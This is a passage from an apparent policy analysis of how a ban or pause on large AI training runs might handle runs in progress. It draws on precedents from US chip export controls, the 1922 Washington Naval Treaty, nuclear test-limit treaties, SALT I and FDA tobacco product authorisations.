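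This rule would create much less of a deadline rush than a ban, because each model's waiting period would start when the model was finished. A developer that finished a week late could use its model a week later, instead of losing the right to finish it. The rule would still need an effective date, but finishing just before that date would let a developer use its model at most 90 days sooner. Lawmakers would not need to grandfather runs in progress, because those runs could continue.

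They would still have to define what counts as a new model. Nesov guesses that developers produce successive releases by extending the same training run. If so, a developer could start the waiting period with an early checkpoint and keep training in the meantime. A regulator could instead start the waiting period only when all training ends, but then every small repair would restart it unless the law allowed a limited amount of further compute. Enforcement would also depend on seeing how a company uses its models internally. Inspectors could not check this by counting chips alone, but evaluators with staff-like access might be able to.

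A waiting period would also let developers make each model more powerful than the last. If they cannot make the next model safe, a 90-day wait only postpones the danger. For people who think a single frontier model could cause a catastrophe, that is a strong reason to prefer a ban despite its harder transition.

### What critics say

Trump describes AI development as a race that the United States must win, and in September he repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If China kept training, American developers could lose their lead while their unfinished models sat idle. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls, but the domestic pause would start whether or not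 either had succeeded.

The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause lasts. A pause of a few weeks might only slightly reduce the lead that Trump says the country has, but the bill sets no maximum length. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

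Casar also rejected letting companies set their own limits, saying that no other industry works that way. In the announcement, Sanders's Senate office pointed to earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour them. Sanders is a sponsor who wants to regulate these companies, but a voluntary pledge does let a company decide for itself when it must stop, at a time when it has the most to lose by stopping.

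A slowdown could also protect the companies that call for it. Leading developers could keep selling their existing models during a pause, while a newcomer could not train a rival above the threshold. Charters might then favour companies with large legal and safety teams. A private agreement among competitors to slow down raises a similar concern, because antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from jointly limiting what they offer customers. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, but limits that bind several rivals would be harder to arrange without either.

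The charge is only partly convincing against a pause at 10^25 FLOP. The leaders could not build larger models, while smaller developers could keep improving theirs below the threshold. At the lowest estimate of progress cited earlier, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP a year from now would match one that takes almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP today. During a long pause, smaller companies could catch up with some older frontier models, though probably not with the largest.

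Company leaders may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from a rule that slows their rivals. Lawmakers could charge companies for the extra profit they make from exempt models during the pause, without having to decide which motive is stronger. The charge would weaken both the protection for incumbents and the incentive to finish a training run before the president signs the bill.

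## Chip purchases made before export controls took effect

American controls on AI chips have imposed real deadlines on developers several times since 2022, which neither the MIRI treaty nor the Sanders and Casar bill has yet done. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires exporters to get a licence before selling advanced chips to China.

The early controls restricted sales but left Chinese companies free to use any chips they already had. This exemption depended on when a chip was delivered and never expired, so companies could keep training models on a chip that reached China the day before a rule took effect for as long as the chip worked.

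### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS issued a general rule on 7 October, and its chip provisions took effect two weeks later. The government's allowances for business under way protected supply chains rather than Chinese buyers. Nvidia could keep filling orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, and a temporary licence let companies keep using Chinese factories until April 2023 for certain goods meant for other countries.

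Nvidia soon offered Chinese companies a legal substitute. It reduced the speed at which its chips exchange data and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. By August 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, the Financial Times reported. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024.

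BIS announced restrictions on the substitutes on 17 October 2023, with a month's notice. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the package's new limits on chipmaking equipment began on 17 November, but its additions to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, took effect immediately. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the limits on its main data-centre chips applied at once, which cut the notice period from 31 days to six. The company had been trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, according to the Wall Street Journal.

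A signed order gave buyers no protection under this rule unless the chips had already shipped. Huxiu reports that the quoted price of an H800 nearly doubled in the week after the announcement, and that dealers were asking 2.45 million yuan (about $335,000) for a server with eight of them.

Chips that arrived before the controls took effect remained useful afterward. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it at the end of 2024, more than a year after BIS restricted the chip.

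### Four months' notice, then none

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives the rule's effective date as 13 January, with compliance generally due from 15 May. That four-month notice period was the longest in any of these rules. But in May the new administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so anyone who had stocked up on chips to avoid it had not needed to.

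Some exporters could also take the withdrawal to mean that Chinese-owned companies outside China no longer needed licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that they still did, because the requirement predated the diffusion rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the intervening year. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, so BIS in effect grandfathered those chips.

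Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit within the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 too. Nvidia told investors that it had no grace period to sell its inventory. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences.

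| Rule | Notice before it applied | Relief for existing business |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100, 2022 | None for Nvidia, two weeks for the general rule | Temporary permission for some supply-chain work |
| A800 and H800, October 2023 | A month, cut to six days for Nvidia's main chips | None for undelivered orders |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Four months | Not needed, as BIS never enforced it |
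| H20, April 2025 | None | None |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Three days | 90 days for existing services, 30 for some goods on their way |

### Telling a rush from ordinary growth

Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia's revenue from China in its whole previous financial year was $17.1 billion. News had come out in January that officials were considering limits on the H20, so fear of a ban probably explains some of these orders. Chinese companies also needed chips to offer DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January, to their own customers.

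The study of early truck purchases tested for stockpiling by looking for a slump in sales after the deadline. That test doesn't work for chips, because a ban stops sales whether or not buyers stocked up beforehand.

Comparing China with countries that faced no such deadline is more useful. In the quarter that included the H20 order, Nvidia's revenue from China was $5.5 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Its revenue from everywhere else rose by 64%. If Chinese revenue had grown at that rate, it would have reached about $4.1 billion, which leaves roughly $1.4 billion unexplained. Adding the $2.5 billion of chips that Nvidia could not ship raises the unexplained amount to $3.9 billion.

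Those figures are rough because Nvidia records revenue by the customer's billing address, and the comparison can't separate fear of a ban from excitement over R1. Still, it suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway, so counting all $16 billion of orders as stockpiling would greatly overstate the rush.

Buying chips early is also a cheap precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company buys $1 billion of chips three months sooner than it needs them, at a cost of $50 million in interest and lost value. If a ban would cost the company $1 billion and the early order has an 80% chance of arriving in time, the earlier condition for rushing becomes p × 0.8 × $1 billion > $50 million, so the purchase is worthwhile if p, the chance of a ban, is above about 6%. The company can still use the chips if no ban comes, and may be able to sell them at a profit after a ban.

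### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network did not fall under export controls (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese laboratory could therefore lawfully train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not import. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

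BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop such companies from using American chips to train advanced models. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until January.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. Huxiu puts this at about 750 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was nearly three times that size.

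Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several clauses that make the limit harder to avoid. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit just by splitting a Chinese customer's cluster between two sites. The rule also covers chips exported for another purpose if someone later transfers them for this use.

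Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If they fail, they "face future export restrictions". A separate clause gives 30 days to some shipments already in transit. Morrison Foerster describes no further relief for a training run or a signed cloud contract, so a five-year lease gets the same 90 days as a monthly one.

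The 90 days are still useful to a laboratory with a run in progress. DeepSeek-V3's training took about two months, so a company with a similar cluster already running could have started a run of that size on 19 November and finished before the deadline. A million H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about six times the compute used to train Grok 4. In practice the total would be much lower, because the chips are spread over many sites and some run finished models for customers.

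The operator has to obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. A laboratory whose run would end in March therefore depends on how fast BIS decides and on whether the operator it rents from is willing to apply. The threatened penalty would also affect the operator's future chip supply. An operator that plans to expand therefore has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers, while one that expects to buy no more chips has less to lose.

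BIS had been more lenient in May, when it let data centres keep using the chips they had. Morrison Foerster adds that the new rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments that served Chinese companies were legal. An operator that relied on BIS's old opinions may now have to defend contracts it thought were lawful. Kaplow would reply that BIS never promised to keep its opinions unchanged, but official written advice is a better reason to expect stability than the absence of any rule.

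### How Chinese companies responded

Companies had good reason to expect something like this. In January, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. Huxiu reports that in early November Nvidia began telling its cloud partners that at least 51% of the capacity in new contracts must go to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

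Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) appeared on 12 November, four days before BIS filed the rule. It reported that some companies had contacted data-centre operators to reserve chips, and that a large Chinese cloud provider and smaller laboratories were considering doing the same. They feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tighter controls. Traders in China had also begun to stockpile restricted chips. Reuters relied on three unnamed people and gave no quantities, so the report is good evidence that companies tried to secure chips quickly, but not that they obtained many.

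Those that did reserve chips probably gained little, because the 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing the computing power before BIS published the rule. A reservation for future use does not seem to meet that test.

According to Huxiu, objections from American officials also led Oracle to give up a five-year lease to Tencent on 4 November, before any rule existed. The lease was worth about $7 billion and covered some 100,000 chips, as many as the whole 2024 cluster in the earlier example. A government that can pressure a few suppliers may be able to slow a rush without publishing a cutoff date.

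Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models, agreed to lease B300 chips in Indonesia for about $150 million. It hoped to use them from 2027, reportedly to train its next large model, K4, but Huxiu reports that it has since given up the lease. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely.

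On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba told investors that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The company was still assessing the consequences. DeepSeek was less exposed because it had kept its main training in China, although problems with Huawei's chips had delayed one of its models.

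### Why a training run is harder to hurry

These companies reacted to rumours within days, and some ordered billions of dollars of chips before they knew what a rule would contain. A frontier licensing ban would involve similar companies, with more at stake. But a company can order chips in an afternoon and leave most of the remaining work to the supplier, while a training run requires preparation that extra money can shorten only a little.

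Huxiu describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard disks in their suitcases. The disks held 80 terabytes of data for training on about 300 rented servers. Colleagues at home had spent more than eight weeks refining the data and testing the training program, because mistakes would be hard to correct once the disks had left the country. With only four weeks to prepare before a ban, the company could have rented more servers, but its data and training program would not have been ready.

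Chips are also useful in any quantity, so a company that orders 10,000 and receives 9,000 before the deadline has most of what it wanted. But if a ban exempts only finished models, a developer that is 90% through a training run at the cutoff has no exempt model. It could avoid this by planning a smaller run from the start, or by ending a large one early and calling the last checkpoint the finished model. The chip figures therefore can't show how many additional models a deadline would produce, or how much weaker those models would be than the ones their developers had planned.

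## Half-built warships and a delayed nuclear test limit

Unlike a partial shipment of chips, a half-built battleship or a half-finished training run is not much use until it is complete. When the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington in November 1921, the United States alone had 15 such ships under construction. The resulting treaty had to settle which of them the US Navy could finish.

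### A list of ships instead of a general rule

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the largest warships of the day. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists by name 70 ships that the five navies could keep, rather than exempting any ship past a set stage of completion, such as three-quarters. The three largest navies had to dispose of every other capital ship, "built or building".

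| Navy | Ships on the list | Their tonnage | Tonnage after agreed additions and scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,850 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 558,950 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 301,320 |

France and Italy kept ten ships each. Other tables list the ships to be scrapped and their ages, with an age of zero for unfinished ships such as *Washington* and *South Dakota*. *If Anyone Builds It* cites these tables in the notes to its draft AI treaty, but the draft does not list any models or training runs.

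A list removes the incentive to rush. The treaty took effect when governments exchanged ratifications on 17 August 1923, 18 months after the signing, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). If the treaty had exempted every ship complete by then, navies could have tried to finish several more. Under the list, further work on an unlisted battleship was wasted, and the US Navy stopped building *Washington* two days after the signing.

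The treaty also backdated two provisions to 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. One treated aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction on that day as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. The other was a ten-year break in building most new capital ships.

### The dispute over Mutsu

Hughes's opening plan let each of the three largest navies keep one capital ship completed since the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, lists them as Britain's Hood, America's Maryland and Japan's Nagato. The plan counted Nagato's sister ship, Mutsu, as unfinished, so Japan would have had to scrap it. Japan's delegates replied that Mutsu had entered service a few weeks earlier. Schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of the ship, and the delegates said scrapping it would badly damage public morale.

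Keeping Mutsu would have given Japan two of the newest battleships while its rivals had one each. The three delegations reached a compromise. Japan kept Mutsu and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States could finish Colorado and West Virginia, and Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each. Navy General Board, a naval history site, attributes all five additions to Japan's determination to keep Mutsu.

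Mutsu's official tonnage was 33,800. The two American ships added 65,200 tons and the two British ones up to 70,000, so an argument over one ship led to exemptions for up to 169,000 tons of new battleships, five times Mutsu's tonnage. In return, the United States and Britain gave up six older ships totalling 131,500 tons. Total tonnage therefore grew much less than the number of modern ships did.

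A frontier licensing ban could run into the same difficulty. If lawmakers let one developer finish a run because it is nearly complete, its rivals, including those that have not started one, will ask for runs of their own. Under a treaty, countries would make that demand. Britain's two ships show this risk most clearly, because Britain began building them after the conference.

The size of a country's unfinished programme also affected its bargaining position. Britain had ordered new ships a few weeks before the conference, and Navy General Board describes the orders as bargaining chips that the Treasury never intended to fund. Navy General Board counts the ships as technically under construction in November 1921, while Naval Gazing writes that Britain had no battleships under construction. The two sites disagree on whether a signed order counts. An AI developer could similarly announce a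 huge training run shortly before negotiations and offer to cancel it in return for permission to finish a smaller one.

Percentages would not have settled the argument either, because a shipyard can get different answers by measuring progress in weight, money or hours of work. Naval Gazing puts Colorado and West Virginia at over 90% complete, but West Virginia did not enter service until December 1923, nearly two years after the signing. Either the last tenth of the work went very slowly or the estimate was too high.

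### What became of the other hulls

| Ship | Progress when the treaty was signed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado and West Virginia (US) | Over 90%, by Naval Gazing's estimate | Entered service in 1923 |
| Washington (US) | About 76% | US Navy sank it as a target in November 1924 |
| Six ships of the South Dakota class (US) | 11% to 39% | Went for scrap |
| Lexington and Saratoga (US) | Roughly a quarter to a third | Became aircraft carriers |
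| Tosa (Japan) | Launched but unfinished | Japan tested weapons on it, then sank it in February 1925 |
| Akagi and Kaga (Japan) | Unfinished | Became aircraft carriers |

Washington belonged to the same class as the two ships that the United States finished. It was three-quarters complete, but the navy had to destroy it because the settlement allowed only two more American ships.

The treaty set two deadlines for disposal. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to make each ship unfit for war by removing equipment such as its guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it permanently into a target. The final deadline fell in February 1925, the month Japan sank Tosa. A government could thus end the military danger quickly and leave the slower demolition for later.

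Converting hulls into aircraft carriers saved part of the money already spent on them. The treaty limited new carriers to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons and use hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped. Those ships still counted towards the country's carrier limit, which was 135,000 tons for the United States. Lexington and Saratoga, at 33,000 tons each, used up 49% of it. The treaty also limited the larger carriers to eight guns of more than 6 inches in calibre, to prevent countries from building battleships and classifying them as carriers.

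Japan first chose Akagi and its sister ship Amagi for conversion. An earthquake wrecked Amagi in September 1923, so Japan instead converted Kaga, a battleship it had been due to scrap. The treaty allowed this because it did not specify which two hulls Japan could convert.

The negotiators regarded carriers as lesser, still experimental ships. Twenty years later, carriers had displaced battleships as the most important warships, and Akagi and Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A ban that lets developers reassign a stopped run's chips and staff carries a similar risk, because the permitted use may turn out to matter more than the forbidden one.

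The treaty also limited changes to the ships that navies kept. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship, about 9% of Mutsu's weight, for protection against aircraft and submarines. Most navies could not change the side armour or the number and calibre of the main guns. France and Italy had more freedom, and Britain could finish the work on Renown's armour that it had begun and then suspended.

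An AI law could also allow repairs and defences but not extra striking power, though the same training often improves both in a model. Even with ships, American designers stretched the limit, using the 3,000-ton allowance to build Lexington and Saratoga at around 36,000 tons, although the clause was plainly about improving existing ships.

### The move to cruisers

The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build. Navies soon treated both limits as targets and began building cruisers as close to them as they could, although few earlier cruisers had been that large or so heavily armed.

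The same powers met in London in 1930 to deal with the result. The London Naval Treaty capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The British and Japanese caps roughly matched the number of modern heavy cruisers each country had already built or begun, so countries that had used the gap in the first treaty kept what they had gained.

The bill by Sanders and Casar would leave a similar gap, because it limits the size of each system but not the number of smaller ones. At the speeds assumed earlier, a fifth of Colossus 2 could train a model just under the bill's threshold every 23 hours. Many such models would not add up to one much larger model, but developers would assign their best researchers to getting the most out of the permitted size.

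### A nuclear limit that began 21 months late

On 3 July 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries could keep holding larger tests until 31 March 1976.

The delay let weapon designers finish their work. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, issued a month before the signing, Kissinger (1974) told officials that the limit should begin no earlier than January 1976. Nixon wanted all essential tests above 100 kilotons completed by then. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) proposed a later start, no earlier than July 1976, followed by a temporary allowance of five larger tests a year. The final date fell midway between the two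 proposals.

So the American government planned the rush first and then negotiated a notice period to fit it. Two weeks after the signing, Hoffman's Associated Press report *Testing may increase* quoted an official as saying, "We can do what we want to do in that time frame." The Atomic Energy Commission had reportedly asked for another $89 million that year to speed up testing. The weapons under development included a 400-kiloton warhead for the Minuteman missile, about twice as powerful as the existing one.

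In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1969 to 1973. The US government's list of its own tests shows 12 of at least 200 kilotons between the treaty's signing and the start of the limit, or about seven a year, five times the American rate from 1969 to 1973. Seven of the 12 came in the last three months, including two on 17 March 1976, two weeks before the deadline.

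The Soviet figure is less certain. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976 (Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). Even if all 18 tests in Timerbaev's count took place in 1972 and 1973, at least six must have come later. Some of those may have preceded the signing, so we can't conclude from these counts that the Soviets rushed to test before the limit took effect. Large tests did continue, though, and the biggest Soviet test of 1975 reached 1.3 megatons.

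The American figures are the clearest evidence of a deadline rush in the cases so far. Truck sales and chip orders depend on many things besides a deadline, but here a president ordered the work, officials asked for money to do it, and the tests followed.

### What the early tests were worth

A country could keep and build any warhead it had tested before the limit began. Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told senators that any future high-yield warhead would therefore have to be one the country had already developed (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations hearings, *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties*, 1977). He also told them to assume that the Soviet Union had finished any large tests it considered useful.

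The MIRI draft's exemption for finished models would give AI developers the same incentive to finish work before the limit takes effect, and a 21-month delay would help them far more than it helped weapon designers. In that time, a fifth of Colossus 2 could perform about 6.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 13 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Unlike model weights, though, old warheads wear out. Alfred Starbird, an official at the agency that had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, told the same committee that ageing warheads would eventually need new parts and materials. The country might then have to choose between running a full-scale test and accepting less confidence that the weapon worked.

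Critics thought the delay and the high limit had made the treaty meaningless. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1974) called it worse than nothing and argued that it mostly prevented tests that neither side had meant to hold. Timerbaev partly agrees, writing that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s. According to an American assessment published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union had probably already tested the warheads for its new missiles.

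Ifft considers 150 kilotons a real constraint, because both countries had often tested above it. The American rush supports him to some extent, since a government would hardly pay for twelve large tests it had no use for. But it also supports the critics' complaint about the date, because the United States had done the tests it most wanted by the time the limit applied.

### How the limit held without a treaty in force

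The 1974 treaty left out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, because the Soviet Union still had plans for them. The two countries were to cover these in a separate agreement. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Henry Kissinger suggesting that they finish it before the limit began, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asking what would happen if it was late.

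The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second treaty on 28 May 1976, two months after the limit was due to start, and neither treaty became legally binding until December 1990. But on 31 March 1976 each government made a public statement, as Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* describes. The Soviet Union promised to do nothing incompatible with the treaty, while the United States announced only that it had no plans for larger weapon tests in the immediate future. Both then observed the limit, as far as anyone could measure, for more than 14 years.

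This is a useful precedent for governments that agree on an AI treaty but expect ratification to take years. They can set a date for the limit to begin and observe the limit informally until the treaty is ratified. However, an informal limit can be harder to verify. The two countries had agreed to exchange geological data that would make their measurements more accurate, but only on ratification. Without that data, they could not tell whether a test near the limit had exceeded it.

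The resulting disputes lasted for years. American estimates made some Soviet tests look too large, while British scientists allowed for differences in the rock and got lower figures, which experts eventually accepted as more accurate. The two sides had already agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

They also counted any explosion at a declared weapon test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so inspectors did not have to work out what anyone intended. An AI treaty with exceptions for medicine or self-driving cars could similarly require developers to train those systems at separate sites, although a general-purpose model trained there would need some further check.

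### The last weeks before the 1958 moratorium

Governments had rushed to beat a much shorter deadline 16 years earlier. In August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a one-year pause in all nuclear testing if the Soviet Union paused too. The pause would begin when talks opened on 31 October, which left American laboratories about ten weeks.

Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States held 37 tests in Nevada, or about three every four days. Around half were small experiments to check that a bomb would not detonate fully in an accident. The United States held 77 tests in all of 1958, up from 32 in 1957. The Soviet total rose from 16 to 34, with the last two tests in the first days of November, after the talks had opened.

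The full-year figures make the announcement's effect look larger than it was, because the United States had already held a long series in the Pacific that spring and summer. The laboratories also could not have designed 37 new weapons in ten weeks. They mostly fired devices already well advanced in development.

The pause continued after it formally expired, then ended suddenly. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and began the next day. It held 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined. The United States responded within two weeks, but only with small underground tests, and was not ready for a large series until the following spring.

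The Soviet Union had evidently prepared better than the United States during the pause, so there is a precedent for Finke's worry about developers preparing for the end of a treaty. A pause that lets everyone keep their equipment gives an advantage to whoever is most willing to plan for its failure.

### Counting missiles and submarines under construction

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, also covered unfinished weapons. It froze the numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972, but each could finish those it had begun. The exemption therefore depended on when construction started, and both sides had five weeks' notice of the cutoff.

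Satellites could photograph missile silos as crews dug them, so each country knew roughly what the other had started. Submarines were harder to count because Soviet yards assembled them partly under cover and could order steel or build sections long before a recognisable hull appeared. The two governments disagreed about how many Soviet submarines were under construction.

The United States and the Soviet Union got round the problem by agreeing on launcher numbers, so it no longer mattered much whether a particular hull had been under construction on the day of signing. The protocol set a baseline of 740 launchers on Soviet nuclear submarines, counting those in service and under construction, and 656 on American ones. The Soviet Union could go above its baseline, up to 950, only by retiring older launchers.

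Governments could do the same with training runs by giving each country or developer a fixed amount of compute for finishing existing work and letting it choose which runs to complete. They would then not have to decide whether each run had started. The amount would have to be negotiated, and a developer with nothing under way could use its share to start something new. Lawmakers could prevent that by allowing the compute only for runs on a list.

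### Why a list of training runs would be harder to draw up

For an AI ban, such a list would name each exempt training run and cap its compute, as the 1922 treaty named ships and gave their tonnage. The list would be short because very few companies train frontier models, but the runs would be harder to identify than the ships were. Negotiators could start the naval list from ships that everyone already knew about, since shipyards employ thousands of people and foreign governments could follow a battleship's construction for years. A training run looks like any other work inside a data centre, and proving how far it has progressed is a separate technical problem.

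Developers can also finish a training run much faster than a shipyard could finish a battleship. The naval conference lasted under three months, far too short for anyone to start and finish a battleship. At the speeds assumed earlier, a fifth of Colossus 2 could complete nine runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Governments would therefore have to close the list of grandfathered runs before talks began.

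Stopping a training run is also less final than destroying a ship. When the US Navy sank Washington, it destroyed three years of work. A stopped run's checkpoint survives, so an unlisted run could resume in secret long after the treaty took effect.

Finally, the ships belonged to the governments that signed the treaty. The United States could accept losing the Washington because it kept the Maryland and gained the Colorado. If a government gives up one company's training run to save another's, the first company gets nothing in return unless the law provides compensation, so it would have strong reason to lobby against the list or challenge it in court.

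## Tobacco products kept on sale while licences were decided

The naval powers agreed on a list of ships before their treaty took effect, but a regulator that has to judge thousands of products can't decide on them all in advance. Lawmakers must therefore say what companies may do while they wait for a decision. The US Congress faced this problem in 2009, when it passed the Tobacco Control Act and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco for the first time.

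The Act became law on 22 June 2009 but set an earlier cutoff, exempting products that were on the American market on 15 February 2007. A company needed the FDA's authorisation to sell anything newer, including an old brand with a changed ingredient.

But Congress gave newer products another way to stay on sale. A company that launched a product before 22 March 2011 could keep selling it by filing a report by that date. The report had to claim that the product was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, meaning that any differences raised no new questions about public health. Under the U.S. Code, this provisional permission ended only if the FDA found that the product was not equivalent, and the Act set no time limit for that decision.

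### Three thousand reports in three weeks

Companies had 21 months to file, and nearly all waited until the end. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *New Tobacco Products* (2013) that the FDA had received 50 reports by the end of 2010 and another 3,115 in the last three weeks before the deadline. FDA (2018) later put the total at nearly 3,600.

The FDA was partly to blame for the late filing, because it issued its guidance only 11 weeks before the deadline. Companies also had nothing to gain by filing sooner, since they could sell their products until March 2011 anyway.

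The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Substantial Equivalence* claims that companies also tried to get as many products as possible onto the market in time. That is plausible, but the filing figures can't confirm it. Every newer product needed a report, including those launched before the Act existed, so companies would have filed many of the reports even without a rush to launch.

### Seven years of provisional sales

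The FDA's tobacco science office had 12 staff in June 2010. GAO found that by January 2013 the FDA had received 3,788 equivalence reports, including some for products not yet on sale, and had to write to companies for missing information on 2,559 of them.

The FDA made its first six decisions in June 2013, all on products that were not yet on sale. It had put those first partly because provisional products could lawfully stay in the shops. By September 2015 it had decided only 27 provisional cases, and had refused them all.

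One of the 27 was Camel Crush Bold, a cigarette with a menthol pellet that smokers crush. R.J. Reynolds filed its report four days before the deadline but did not name an older product for comparison, a step the Yale Journal on Regulation calls the most basic. In May 2013 the company named a menthol cigarette with no pellet. The FDA could have rejected the original report almost at once, but it did not order Camel Crush Bold off the market until September 2015, four and a half years after the filing.

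| Position in March 2018 | Provisionally on sale | Not yet on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Nearly 3,600 | More than 2,500 |
| Share resolved | About 30% | 93% |
| Found equivalent | 107 | 601 |
| Found not equivalent | 84 | 202 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 847 | Nearly 900 |

In April 2018 the FDA stopped reviewing about 1,500 of the remaining provisional products, which it considered less likely to raise new health questions. Companies may keep selling them unless something prompts the FDA to review them again. Congress meant the exemption to last until the FDA made a decision, but for these products it became close to permanent.

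### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

In May 2016 the FDA extended the Act to e-cigarettes, effective 8 August. No e-cigarette had been on the market early enough to use the 2007 exemption, so without a transition rule all of them would have become illegal that day. The FDA let those already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. The applications had to show that selling the product was "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a harder test than equivalence.

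The filing deadline then moved repeatedly, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts. The campaign is suing the FDA, so its account is partisan, but the dates come from official documents.

| Source of the deadline | Last day to file | Permission to sell after filing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule, 2016 | August 2018, later November 2018 | One year |
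| FDA guidance, August 2017 | 2022 | Until the FDA decided |
| Federal court | 9 September 2020 | Up to one year |
| Congress, for synthetic nicotine | 14 May 2022 | Until 13 July 2022 |

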